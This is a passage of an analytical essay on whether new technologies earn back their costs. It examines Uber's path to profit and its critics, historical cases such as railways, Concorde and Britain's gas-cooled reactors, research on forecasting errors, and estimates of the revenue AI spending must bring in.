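Uber and Lyft own almost no cars because their drivers supply them, so critics argued less about capital than about whether each ride brought in more than it cost. Uber had accumulated $32.8 billion of losses by the end of 2022. It made its first annual operating profit in 2023 and earned $5.6 billion in 2025.

### The economics of one ride

A ride-hailing company passes most of each passenger's payment to the driver. The share it keeps is called the take rate. The company uses this money to pay for insurance, card fees, computing, its own staff and any incentives, which are discounts for passengers and bonuses for drivers. The figures below are invented.

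| | Building up a city | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Full fare | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Driver's pay | $16.00 | $15.00 |
| Company's share (take rate) | $4.00 (20%) | $5.00 (25%) |
| Insurance, card fees and computing | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Discounts and bonuses | $4.00 | $0.50 |
| Left for overheads and profit | −$2.50 | $2.00 |

The result improves by $4.50 a ride, although the driving costs as much as before. Drivers give up $1.00 of that in basic pay, and the other $3.50 comes from passengers and drivers who no longer receive incentives. Overheads such as engineers' salaries stay much the same as the number of rides grows, so the overhead per ride falls. If overheads are $2 billion a year, a company with a billion rides a year breaks even, while one with four billion makes $1.50 a ride.

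### How large the market was

In June 2014 investors put $1.2 billion into Uber at a valuation of $17 billion. Damodaran (2014), a finance professor at New York University, estimated that it was worth $5.9 billion. He expected Uber to be very profitable but thought its market was too small to justify the price. He estimated that the world spent $100 billion a year on taxis and limousines and that this would grow to $183 billion by 2024. He assumed that Uber would win a tenth of this market, keep 20 per cent of fares as revenue and make an operating profit of 40 per cent of revenue.

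Bill Gurley, an early investor who sat on Uber's board, replied on his blog, Above the Crowd (2014), that the market could be 25 times larger than Damodaran had estimated. He argued that a cheaper and more reliable service would attract people who rarely took taxis. As more people used it, drivers would spend less time waiting between rides, so Uber could cut fares without cutting their hourly earnings, and lower fares would attract still more riders. Gurley called the price elasticity high but gave no figure. As evidence, he cited San Francisco, where Uber's chief executive said the company's sales were already several times the $120 million once spent there on taxis and limousines. Gurley also put the cost of owning the world's cars at $6 trillion a year and supposed that services like Uber might replace 2.5 to 12.5 per cent of it.

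In 2025 customers paid Uber $193.5 billion, 19 per cent more than the year before, according to Futu's *Uber Technologies*, a summary of the company's annual report. That implies about $163 billion in 2024, the year for which Damodaran had made his forecast.

| | Damodaran's forecast for 2024 | Uber in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' payments | $18 billion | $163 billion |
| Revenue | $3.6 billion | $44.0 billion |
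| Operating profit | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Operating profit as share of revenue | 40% | 6% |

Gurley's estimate of Uber's size was much closer. His multiple of 25 implied about $250 billion in customer payments, though he set no date for reaching it. But only about half of Uber's actual total came from rides. Most of the rest came from delivering meals and groceries, which Gurley had deliberately left out and Damodaran had not considered. Customer payments were about nine times Damodaran's forecast, but operating profit was only twice his forecast because Uber kept a much smaller share of payments as profit than he had assumed.

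Damodaran was right about competition, though. Gurley expected Uber's size to help it everywhere, but in *Possible, Plausible and Probable*, Damodaran (2014) replied that having many drivers in New York would not help much in Miami, so different companies might win in different places. Uber sold its Chinese business to Didi in 2016, merged its Russian business into Yandex's under a 2017 deal, and sold its South-East Asian business to Grab in 2018.

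### Horan's case

Hubert Horan, a consultant with 40 years of experience in transport, mainly airlines, made the fullest argument that Uber could not become profitable. *Can Uber Ever Deliver?* (Horan 2016), the first of a long series of articles, used financial statements leaked to the press. Uber lost $2 billion on revenue of $1.4 billion in the year to September 2015. Amazon lost $1.4 billion on twice Uber's revenue in its worst four quarters. Horan calculated that Uber's passengers were paying only 41 per cent of the cost of their trips, while investors paid the rest.

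He then argued that growth would not close the gap. Drivers, vehicles and fuel make up 85 per cent of the cost of a taxi service, and none of them gets much cheaper as a company expands. A software company, by contrast, can serve another user for almost nothing. In a century of motor taxis, no operator had used lower costs to spread from city to city.

Uber's results seemed to confirm this. Its revenue grew more than sixfold in the year to June 2015, but its loss before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items only narrowed from 115 to 108 per cent of revenue. The loss fell to 62 per cent in the first half of 2016, when Uber cut drivers' share of passengers' payments from 83 to 77 per cent. Horan calculated that the loss would have been 122 per cent if drivers had kept their old share.

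This left market power, the ability to raise prices because customers have nowhere else to go. Horan's fourth article (2016) argued that Uber had always aimed for an unregulated monopoly. His editor, Yves Smith, doubted in an introduction to the article that Uber could get one, since rivals could easily copy the app and drivers already worked for several services at once. *Uber's Path of Destruction* (Horan 2019) concluded only that Uber had no hope of lasting profits from rides "in competitive markets".

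### What the 41 per cent measured

Horan's estimates of Uber's losses were good. He expected a loss of nearly $3 billion in 2016, and Uber's accounts, published in 2019, showed an operating loss of $3.0 billion. But his figure of 41 per cent is Uber's revenue of $1.4 billion divided by its expenses of $3.4 billion. Both amounts leave out the drivers' share of fares, which was taken out before Uber counted its revenue, so the figure is not the share of a trip's cost that passengers paid.

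If $1.4 billion was 17 per cent of what passengers paid, they paid about $8.2 billion. Drivers kept $6.8 billion of that. Their share plus Uber's expenses gives a full cost of $10.2 billion, of which passengers covered 80 per cent. Higher fares, smaller discounts and lower driver pay could plausibly close a gap of 20 per cent, but not one of 59 per cent.

Horan also wrote that fares would have had to quadruple for Uber to make a $2 billion profit in 2015. That is true if drivers take 83 cents of every extra dollar. If Uber had kept the whole increase, fares would have had to rise by about half, ignoring passengers who would have stopped riding.

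By 2025 Uber's customers were paying 103 per cent of the full cost of rides, deliveries and freight, calculated in the same way. They paid $193.5 billion, and Uber made an operating profit of $5.6 billion after covering that cost.

### What Uber and Lyft have earned

The yearly figures come from *Uber Technologies, Inc* (edgar.tools), which reproduces the company's filings. The latest quarter's figures come from *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (secwatch.observer, 2026).

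| | Revenue | Operating profit | Net profit | Accumulated losses at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $17.5 billion | −$3.8 billion | −$0.5 billion | $23.6 billion |
| 2022 | $31.9 billion | −$1.8 billion | −$9.1 billion | $32.8 billion |
| 2023 | $37.3 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.9 billion | $30.6 billion |
| 2024 | $44.0 billion | $2.8 billion | $9.9 billion | $20.7 billion |
| 2025 | $52.0 billion | $5.6 billion | $10.1 billion | $10.6 billion |
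| July to September 2026 | $14.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.5 billion | not given |

Uber's net profit is a poor guide to its business. Its 2022 loss included a $7.0 billion fall in the value of its investments, such as shares in other companies. Its profits included tax credits of $5.8 billion in 2024 and $4.3 billion in 2025, which Uber recorded because its past losses will reduce its future tax bills. Without those credits, its accumulated losses at the end of 2025 would have been about $20.7 billion.

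Lyft, which operates mainly in North America and has no food-delivery business, also reported a small profit for 2024, about $23 million on revenue of $5.8 billion.

### Where the improvement came from

Uber's operating result improved by $7.4 billion between 2022 and 2025, because its revenue less direct costs, such as insurance and card fees, rose by $8.5 billion while its overheads rose by only $1.1 billion. Uber spread its overheads over far more business rather than cutting them.

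The comparison has to start from revenue less direct costs because revenue alone is misleading. In Britain, for example, Uber counted the whole fare as revenue and the driver's pay as a cost. Britain supplied $10.6 billion of its revenue in 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Note 13*. Dividing by the number of trips, which includes deliveries, separates the effect of scale from that of higher charges:

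| Per trip | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue less direct costs | $1.53 | $1.52 |
| Overheads | $1.28 | $1.11 |
| Operating profit | $0.25 | $0.41 |

All of the gain in 2025 came from lower overheads per trip. Horan was right that driving does not get cheaper with scale, but Uber's own costs per trip fell as it grew, and they had made up a third of the full cost of its trips in 2015. Lyft's thin profit fits this explanation, since it spreads the cost of its engineers over far fewer rides.

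Sales and marketing, which includes many of Uber's customer discounts, was the most important overhead. It cost $4.8 billion in 2021 and $4.9 billion in 2025, while revenue tripled. Weaker competition probably helped. Uber had left China, Russia and South-East Asia, so it no longer had to pay for price wars there, and it kept a stake in Grab worth $2.7 billion at the end of 2025. The accounts do not show how much of the saving came from these exits and how much from customers who had formed a habit.

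Uber's delivery business made a profit of $3.6 billion in 2025 and its rides business $7.9 billion, before depreciation, pay in shares and shared costs. Delivery supplied more than two fifths of that year's growth in the two businesses' combined profit. If Uber had lost all of delivery's profit and still paid all the shared costs, its operating profit would have been about $2.0 billion in 2025 and $0.3 billion in 2024. Rides were therefore profitable by 2025 even when charged with all the shared costs. Uber opened an advertising division in 2022, but advertising's share of the profit is unclear because Uber's *Form 10-K* for 2025 includes it in the results for rides and delivery.

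The evidence on fares and driver pay is weakest, though the 2016 cut is well documented. Horan (2021) attributed Uber's smaller losses to squeezing drivers and restaurants, and Horan (2023) stressed Uber's use of personal data to set individual prices for drivers and passengers. The flat first row of the table suggests that neither practice raised the average trip's contribution in 2025, but that average includes deliveries, so it could hide a higher take rate on rides.

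### Judging the forecast

As late as August 2021, Horan (2021) used the phrase "no hope of real profits" in a title. Uber made an operating profit two years later, so he was wrong about whether profit would come. In 2023 he wrote that Uber was not really profitable yet but was getting closer. After adjusting the figures and examining the causes of an $8 billion improvement at Uber, Horan (2025) accepted that both companies had made a profit in 2024.

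His account of how Uber would become profitable held up better. Uber cut drivers' share, reduced discounts and left markets where it faced strong rivals, as someone who expected profit to come from market power would have predicted. But market power alone does not explain why overheads per trip kept falling. Uber also does not have a monopoly. Its own annual report describes low barriers to entry, and Lyft survives in its largest market. The condition "in competitive markets" can also make the forecast impossible to disprove, because a critic can treat every profit as proof that the market is not competitive. Changing Lanes' *Whatever Happened to the Uber Bezzle?* calls the best critics' arguments detailed and numerate. Their weakness was to treat the losses Uber made while buying market share as the permanent cost of a ride.

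### What the investors earned

Investors had put $25.9 billion into Uber before it first sold shares to the public in May 2019. Three weeks after the sale, Boing Boing reported that more than 80 per cent of this money had bought shares that were now worth less than investors had paid. The shares then traded at about $40. They reached $71.26 on 4 November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber (UBER) Climbs 4.4% on Q3 2026 Earnings Report Day* (2026), a rise of about 8 per cent a year. Investors who had paid more than $40 before the 2019 sale have earned less than 8 per cent a year.

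People who bought Uber shares in the public sale at $45 have gained about 6 per cent a year, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose about 14 per cent a year. By that comparison, most of the money that paid for Uber's losses earned less than a normal return.

The earliest investors did much better. Uber's shares were worth about $147 billion in November 2026, eight times the company's value after the June 2014 investment. An investor from that round has earned at least 10 per cent a year unless later share issues reduced the original stake by more than three fifths. Even investors who paid the price Damodaran considered excessive have therefore probably done well, so his valuation was probably too low.

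Uber has needed little capital for equipment, spending only $336 million on it in 2025, but driverless cars could change that. Szumski (2026), in the Morningstar analysis *Uber Earnings*, warns that Waymo, one of the largest driverless operators, has increasingly entered American cities without Uber, making it more likely that Uber will have to finance such cars itself. A $100,000 car that lasts five years must earn about $72 a day above its running costs to return 10 per cent, whereas a human driver's car costs Uber nothing while parked.

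### Subsidies that failed

MoviePass, an American subscription service, cut its price in August 2017 to $9.95 a month for up to one cinema ticket a day. It generally paid cinemas the full price, about $9 on average, so it kept 95 cents from a subscriber who saw one film a month and lost $8.05 on one who saw two. More than three million people had subscribed by mid-2018. MoviePass ran short of money and closed in September 2019.

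Uber's passengers pay for every ride, so frequent passengers bring in more revenue. MoviePass charged a flat price, so frequent filmgoers only added to its costs. Critics see the same weakness in flat-price AI subscriptions. Raising the price would not have solved the problem, because MoviePass paid about the box-office price for each ticket and therefore lost money on any subscriber who saved money. Without a discount from cinemas, it could profit only from subscribers who paid more than their tickets would have cost.

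Rapid grocery services such as Gorillas and Getir promised delivery within minutes from small local warehouses, often with couriers on hourly pay. If, for example, a $30 order leaves $9 after the cost of the goods, packing costs $2 and a courier costs $18 an hour, the company loses $2 on each order before rent when couriers make two deliveries an hour. At four deliveries an hour, it keeps $2.50. But a courier who has to leave within minutes can seldom wait to combine several orders, and someone has to be on duty even when few customers are buying. Uber, by contrast, pays most of its drivers by the trip, so they bear much of the cost of waiting. Getir bought Gorillas in December 2022 and in 2024 withdrew its rapid service from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States.

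## When the arithmetic worked and when it failed

The table scores ten arguments about the six technologies. The last column gives the rough number of years from the forecast until traffic figures or financial accounts could show whether the critic's own claim was right.

| Critic and date | Input held fixed | Unit covers its running cost | Operating profit | Normal return to first investors | Gain to society | Years until clear |
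|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways: Mill and McCulloch, 1836–37 | Length of journeys; cost of building | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | 7 |
| British railways: Lardner, 1846 | Revenue per mile | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | 5 |
| Electric light in homes: Preece, 1879 | Resistance of the lamp | Yes | Yes, small | Not at Pearl Street | Probably | 4 |
| Electric street lights in Britain: city officials, 1882 | Price of gas | No | Rarely | No | No estimate | 1 |
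| Telephone line to San Francisco: AT&T directors, about 1910 | Calls as the only use | Probably | Unclear | Probably not | No estimate | 30 |
| American farm lines: utilities, 1935 | Cost of a line; cost of credit | Yes | Enough to repay loans | Yes, at 2.88% | Yes | 10 |
| Long-distance fibre: traffic sceptics, about 2000 | Growth rate of traffic | Barely | Rarely | No | No estimate | 2 |
| Cloud computing: Amazon's investors, 2006 | Range of services sold | Yes | Yes | Yes | No estimate | 9 |
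| Ride-hailing: Horan, 2016 | Drivers' share; overheads per ride | Yes | Yes, from 2023 | Mostly not | No estimate | 7 |
| Starlink: critics, 2019–22 | Launch and terminal costs; rural homes as the customers | Yes | Yes | Not yet known | No estimate | 4 to 7 |

Seven of the ten eventually made an operating profit or earned enough to repay their loans. Only three clearly gave the first investors a normal return, and in one of those the investor was a government agency that asked for 2.88 per cent.

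Critics did worst when they claimed that nobody could run the service as a business. Preece, Horan and Starlink's critics were wrong, and only the officials who rejected electric street lights were right. Critics who doubted that a technology would earn back its construction cost were right about as often as they were wrong. Lardner and the fibre sceptics were right, and AT&T's directors probably were. Mill, McCulloch, the farm utilities and Amazon's investors were wrong.

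### Short deadlines, countable markets and large gaps

The calculations that held up were about revenue due within a few years from a market that could be measured. Critics had access to coach tax records, city gas bills and the fibre companies' sales. In all three cases the outcome was clear within about five years, which left little time for costs to fall or new customers to appear.

The railway builders also needed far more revenue than they could expect. Railway revenue in 1851 was 60 per cent above the ceiling estimated from coach traffic, but still less than half of what investors needed. Smaller gaps did close. For example, Uber's fares fell a fifth short of trip costs in 2015, and a typical farm could pay only three-quarters of the yearly charge for a utility line.

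Calculations failed when they held fixed something that was about to change:

- a cost that was falling steeply, as with Starlink's launches and terminals;
- a price or discount that the company could change later, as with Uber's incentives;
- the list of people who would pay, as with Amazon's database customers and the ships and governments that buy from Starlink.

Three cases fit neither pattern. The railways of the 1830s had a countable market and a short deadline, and building them did not become cheaper, yet the doubters were wrong. The railways survived because shareholders accepted a low return. The farm lines did become cheaper, but ordinary farms could afford them only with government credit. Both outcomes depended on the cost of capital. AT&T's directors overlooked the radio networks that later rented the company's lines, but they were probably right that the San Francisco line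 would not repay its cost within a normal period.

Anyone can find a pattern in ten cases after the event, so it helps to know how large forecasting errors are in bigger samples.

### Errors in traffic forecasts

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) compared forecast with actual traffic in the opening year of 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Its best-known finding is that passenger forecasts for 25 of the 27 railways in the sample were too high by 105.6 per cent on average, so the trains carried about half the expected number of people. Including the other two, German lines the study excluded as outliers, lowers the average to 65.2 per cent.

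Road forecasts were also inaccurate, but the errors went in both directions. Traffic differed from the forecast by more than 20 per cent on half of the 183 road projects, and on average it was 9.5 per cent above forecast.

Opening-year traffic may be a harsh test of a forecast, since British railways in the 1830s took several years to reach theirs. American evidence suggests that traffic does not always catch up. The Federal Transit Administration's *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021) describes ten early federally funded transit lines whose ridership the agency checked again in 2007, at least 17 years after they opened. On average they carried 42 per cent of the forecast ridership, and none carried more than 76 per cent.

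Later American projects did better, averaging 67 per cent of forecast ridership in a 2003 review and 75 per cent in a 2007 review. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reports that 48 per cent of projects in the 2020 review came within 20 per cent of predicted ridership. The comparable shares, on slightly different definitions, were 47 per cent (9 of 19) in 2003 and 44 per cent (8 of 18) in 2007, so most of the improvement on this measure came before 2003. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found no improvement over 30 years in their international sample.

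*Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) reports that rail projects also cost 44.7 per cent more than planned on average, after inflation. If a line costs that much more and carries 51.4 per cent fewer passengers, each passenger has to repay about three times as much capital as the planners expected. The two averages come from different samples, so the combined figure is only a rough guide. It still suggests that a critic who accepts a rail promoter's own figures is being generous to the project.

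Flyvbjerg attributes the errors mainly to promoters who deliberately understate costs and overstate traffic to win approval. He argues that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the truth. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that honest mistakes can also produce one-sided errors among the projects that get built. Suppose 100 proposed lines would each return 5 per cent, and honest forecasters put half of them at 3 per cent and half at 7. A government that approves only forecasts above 6 per cent will build 50 lines, and all of them will return two points less than forecast. The 100 forecasts were right on average, but the 50 that were too low are never tested because those lines are not built.

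Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated how forecasting errors affect selection, using 461 road and rail schemes that competed for places in a Swedish investment plan. They gave each scheme random errors and selected the 100 that appeared best. The selected schemes fell short of their forecasts on average, and choosing more strictly made the shortfall larger. They were still better than schemes picked at random, so the forecasts were useful despite the errors.

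But selection cannot easily explain the whole difference between rail and road. Governments choose among road projects too, yet roads carried slightly more traffic than forecast. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is also substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

Pessimists can also be wrong because they assume a temporary condition will last. Danish road traffic fell after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, and forecasters adjusted their models as if the change were permanent. Traffic then boomed in the 1980s, and the average forecasting error grew from 3 to 55 per cent. Critics who judged British railways by the depression years of 1837 to 1842 made a similar mistake.

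### Errors in cost forecasts

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for future costs on data from 62 technologies. For each year in the data, they fitted a formula to the earlier years only, forecast the later ones and measured the error. The two most important formulas were

Wright's law: cost = a × (cumulative output)^−w

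Moore's law: cost = b × e^(−mt)

where t is time in years and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. Wright's law is the experience curve. Moore's law, in this general form, makes cost fall by a fixed percentage each year, however much anyone produces.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but only by a small margin, because output in most of the 62 technologies grew at a steady rate. If cumulative output grows by 40 per cent a year, it doubles about every two years, and a fall of 20 per cent per doubling equals a fall of about 10 per cent a year. The formulas give different forecasts only when growth slows, and the data contained few such cases. The difference matters to a critic because, under Wright's law, costs keep falling only if someone keeps buying, possibly at prices that lose money.

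*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that the two laws' errors usually had the same direction and a similar size, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Nagy and colleagues illustrated the uncertainty by forecasting the cost of household solar power from data up to 2009. They predicted 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11). They therefore expected a typical error of a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

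Arithmetic that holds costs nearly fixed can fail badly. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year and none reached 6 per cent, but the cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, the average projection would leave the cost at 77 per cent of its starting level, while the actual rate reduced it to 20 per cent, so the projected cost was almost four times the actual cost.

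Many of the models behind such projections already used Wright's law, but their builders had also limited how fast solar power could spread and set a "floor" below which its cost could not fall. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them. Like the claim that a technology will "never" pay for itself, a floor of this kind holds an input fixed without a stated physical or commercial reason.

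Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against their 2019 costs. Some forecasts came from asking experts and others from two formulas. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, but both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology.

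Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. The 62 technologies are a favourable sample, since each needed at least ten years of unbroken data on cost and output, which excludes products that failed quickly. Assuming that a technology's cost will stay fixed is therefore usually about right, but it can be badly wrong for the few technologies that improve quickly.

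These groups are hard to tell apart early. The formulas need years of data, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes that expert judgement is often the only source for a new technology. It may be better to ask experts how complex a design is and how much it must vary between customers, then look up how costs fell for similar products. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports a 2024 test of this method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, in which 83 to 100 per cent of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. The researchers already knew how costs had changed for those three technologies, which made the test easier than a real forecast.

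The method would have helped with several cases in the table. Starlink's terminals and Amazon's servers are mass-produced, unlike an hour of a driver's time.

### How much of the gain innovators keep

Even a correct forecast of falling costs is little help in predicting who benefits. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies kept about 2.2 per cent of the gain from new technology between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his paper. Customers received nearly all the rest through lower prices.

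By one estimate, innovators keep about 7 per cent of the gain from an innovation in the first year. That share then shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as patents expire and competitors copy the idea, so after ten years it is below 1 per cent.

The 2.2 per cent counts only profit above a normal return on capital, so it does not mean that investors lost money. It is also not comparable with the 7 per cent of the social return that American railroads captured in 1890, because that figure includes the normal return. The 2.2 per cent is an average across very different industries: drug companies with strong patents may keep a large share of the value they create, while nobody can charge for most advances in weather forecasting.

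Nordhaus applied the estimate to the technology shares of the late 1990s. If companies could keep 90 per cent of the gains from faster progress in computing and telecommunications, the value of their shares should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. At the historical rate of capture, the rise should have been about $400 billion. He suggested that investors may have been right about the technology but overestimated how much of the benefit its makers could keep. The fibre companies fit that explanation, but AWS is a large exception.

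### Concorde

All six technologies in the table spread. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, did not, and its critics were right from the start.

In 1959 a British committee recommended building a supersonic airliner. It estimated that development would cost £78 million to £95 million and that there was a market for 500 long-range aircraft, according to San José State University. By 1962 the development estimate had risen to £150–170 million. That June, Henry Brooke, a Treasury minister, told a cabinet committee that he did not think the aircraft commercially viable (Owen 2002, *Concorde*). He later pointed out that neither the manufacturers nor the state airline BOAC would risk their own money. The cabinet approved the project anyway, and Britain and France signed a treaty in November.

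| | Estimate in 1962 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | £150–170 million | £1,126 million |
| Aircraft | 150–170 sold | 16 built, 9 sold |
| Development cost per aircraft | About £1 million | £70 million |

Julian Amery, the aviation minister, gave the cabinet the sales estimate, but the forecast in another cabinet paper was substantially below 170. The development total comes from a ministerial answer in Hansard (1981), the record of the British Parliament. Inflation, a fall in the pound and repeated design changes account for much of the increase.

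Concorde's sales did not even cover the cost of making the aircraft. By the end of 1979 British manufacturers had spent £368 million on production and received £147 million for aircraft, engines and spares. The French companies recovered less than half of their production costs. A longer production run might have made each aircraft cheaper to build, but there were no more buyers. By the end of 1980 the net cost to the British public was £849 million.

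Demand had looked much stronger in 1967, when 16 airlines held 74 options. These only reserved places in the delivery queue, and the head of the British manufacturer called them "phoney orders". Pan American gave up its places in January 1973, and the other foreign airlines followed.

There were good engineering reasons to expect that Concorde's economics would not improve much. It weighed 400,000 pounds at take-off, of which half was fuel and 25,000 pounds was payload, so it carried eight pounds of fuel for each pound of payload. That made it very vulnerable to the rise in oil prices in 1973. No one could eliminate the sonic boom either, so airlines flew it at supersonic speed only over water, which ruled out many routes.

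Concorde eventually made an operating profit. In 1979 the British government let British Airways write off what it had paid for its aircraft, and the British and French governments gave the unsold ones to their state airlines. Owen counts 14 of the 16 aircraft as effectively free. The Los Angeles Times' *NASP's Cost to Soar Beyond SST* reports that the British Airways fleet became profitable in 1982. As with the Channel Tunnel, an operator could make money once somebody else had absorbed the construction costs.

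Brooke's doubts had little effect. The new government of 1964 wanted to cancel the aircraft, but the treaty had no exit clause and government lawyers feared French legal action. In 1973 a parliamentary committee criticised the decision to commit to the whole project in a single stage, with no points at which Britain could withdraw.

### Britain's gas-cooled reactors

In 1977 the economist David Henderson, who had worked at the Ministry of Aviation, estimated the combined losses of Concorde and another British programme, the Advanced Gas-Cooled Reactor (AGR), a design for nuclear power stations. *When Missions Fail* (2023) puts his estimate at about £33 billion in 2023 prices. Both programmes had begun long before, so the losses were easier to estimate than they would have been at the outset. In a later article in Nuclear Engineering International, Henderson judged his figures "arguably not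 far off the mark".

The reactors' later history supports him. Kay writes in *Britain’s ‘great leap forward’ was start of nuclear power failure* that the economics of Britain's nuclear stations were hopeless even after their owners had written their capital cost down almost to zero. New gas-fired power stations had made electricity cheaper, and British Energy, which ran the reactors, collapsed in 2002. Concorde could cover its running costs after a write-off, but the reactors lost to a competitor whose costs had fallen, much as electric street lights in Britain had lost to cheap gas.

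### Why nobody has a base rate

The table cannot provide a base rate, meaning the share of all never-pays arguments that turned out to be right, because people remember railways, electricity and telephones for having spread. Suppose critics said that 100 new technologies would never pay for themselves, and 20 of those technologies did. If historians remember all 20 successes but only five of the 80 failures, the critics will appear to have been wrong 80% of the time, when they were wrong 20% of the time.

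Selection also affects the patterns in the table. Critics who assumed that a cost would stay fixed were usually wrong about technologies that spread, because the cost changed. Many critics of technologies that failed to spread made the same assumption, and those costs did not change. The table therefore makes the assumption look riskier than it is.

Remembered failures are not a representative sample either. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* suggests that Henderson's article did much to make Concorde and the AGR the standard British examples of state waste, and that the Treasury has been too afraid of large projects ever since. In a 1974 House of Lords debate (Hansard), a supporter of Concorde cited a remembered success instead, recalling that BOAC had expected the VC10, an earlier British airliner, not to pay, and that it had become a great success.

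If a critic persuades investors or a government to abandon a project, nobody finds out whether it would have paid for itself. Eliasson and Fosgerau had to simulate errors for the Swedish schemes partly because no database records outcomes for unbuilt projects.

The count also depends on its end date and on how a case is defined. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) notes that canals built in the early nineteenth century lost much of their purpose when railways arrived. A canal could therefore look like a success in one decade and a failure in a later one. British railways could be counted as one case, two booms or several hundred companies, and the answer would differ each time.

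A fairer count would start from a list written before the results were known. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* did this with technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had named as coming breakthroughs, and found that the magazine's forecasts were poor. But the editors chose technologies they found promising, and such a list contains no calculations that a historian could check.

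American public transport comes closer to a complete record of forecasts and results. Since 2005, federal law has required builders of large transit projects that receive certain federal grants to compare forecast and actual cost and ridership two years after opening, and to report the results even if they are unfavorable. But the record covers only projects that won funding, and it measures ridership and cost rather than whether a line repaid the money spent on it.

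## The argument that AI cannot pay for itself, 2023 to 2026

The claims of AI spending's critics are easier to check than those of most earlier critics, because they published dated estimates while companies were still building the data centres, and some of those companies have since reported results. The best-known estimates come from David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, who calculates how much revenue AI must bring in. His figure rose from $200 billion in September 2023 to $1.5 trillion in July 2026. AI sales have grown far beyond what he first assumed, but so has the spending they have to cover.

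### Cahn's sum

Cahn began with sales of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. The calculation by Cahn, in *AI’s $200B Question*, has three steps:

- Nvidia, the main supplier, was on course to sell $50 billion of GPUs a year;
- each dollar spent on a GPU required about another dollar for the energy to run it, which made $100 billion;
- the company using the chips needed a 50 per cent margin, so its customers had to pay $200 billion.

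The total includes no profit for the cloud company that owns the data centre. Cahn then estimated revenue, counting the $1 billion a year that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was reportedly earning and assuming $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple and $5 billion each for six other companies. He called the resulting $71 billion extremely generous, but it was still more than $125 billion short of the total.

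He has repeated the exercise three times. The first two columns of figures below were calculated backwards from the totals Cahn (2026) gives for each date in *AI's $1.5T Question*.

| | Nvidia's yearly chip sales | Doubled for other data-centre costs | Doubled again for margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
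| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The last column shows what one year's purchases must bring in over their whole working life, whereas the $71 billion was revenue for a single year. The two are comparable only if spending stays level. If companies spend $100 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years, each year's purchases must bring in $40 billion a year, or $200 billion over their life. Once five years' purchases are running together, they must bring in $200 billion a year.

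Spending has risen, so the latest total overstates what AI has to earn now. Cahn estimates that AI has to earn roughly $3 trillion to pay for everything bought since ChatGPT appeared, or about $600 billion a year over five years.

The first doubling has also come to cover different costs. In 2023 it covered energy. By 2024 it also covered buildings and backup generators, and in 2026 Cahn described it as capital spending other than chips. In the latest version, the final 50 per cent margin therefore has to cover electricity and staff.

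### How the forecasts have done

The gap between AI revenue and capital spending remained in 2025. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* estimates that year's direct AI revenue at $40 billion to $60 billion, against about $300 billion of capital spending on AI. That revenue was still below the $71 billion that Cahn had published as a generous guess two years earlier.

Cahn's list of companies, however, left out Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's annualized sales were about $87 million in January 2024, according to InterCapital. In the third quarter of 2026 they were $68 billion, almost as much as Cahn had allowed for all eleven companies together. Critics of Amazon's cloud business had made a similar mistake by leaving out products the business had not yet begun to sell. Cahn acknowledged in July 2026 that AI coding had given the industry a clearer way to earn back its spending.

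Cahn's forecast of a glut was also wrong, or at least very early. His 2024 update, Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, reported that the chip shortage had largely ended and predicted one "final surge" in demand when Nvidia's next chip arrived. Nvidia's data-centre sales then doubled from the 2024 rate, to $75.2 billion in one quarter of early 2026, according to Wang and Chen. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, who argued in 2021 that large companies overpaid for the cloud, now says that customers buy practically every GPU before it is made. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reports his remarks in *顶尖风投a16z*, along with a colleague's observation that GPU prices had fallen and then recovered. The firm had just launched a fund to invest in AI infrastructure, so it had an interest in describing demand as strong.

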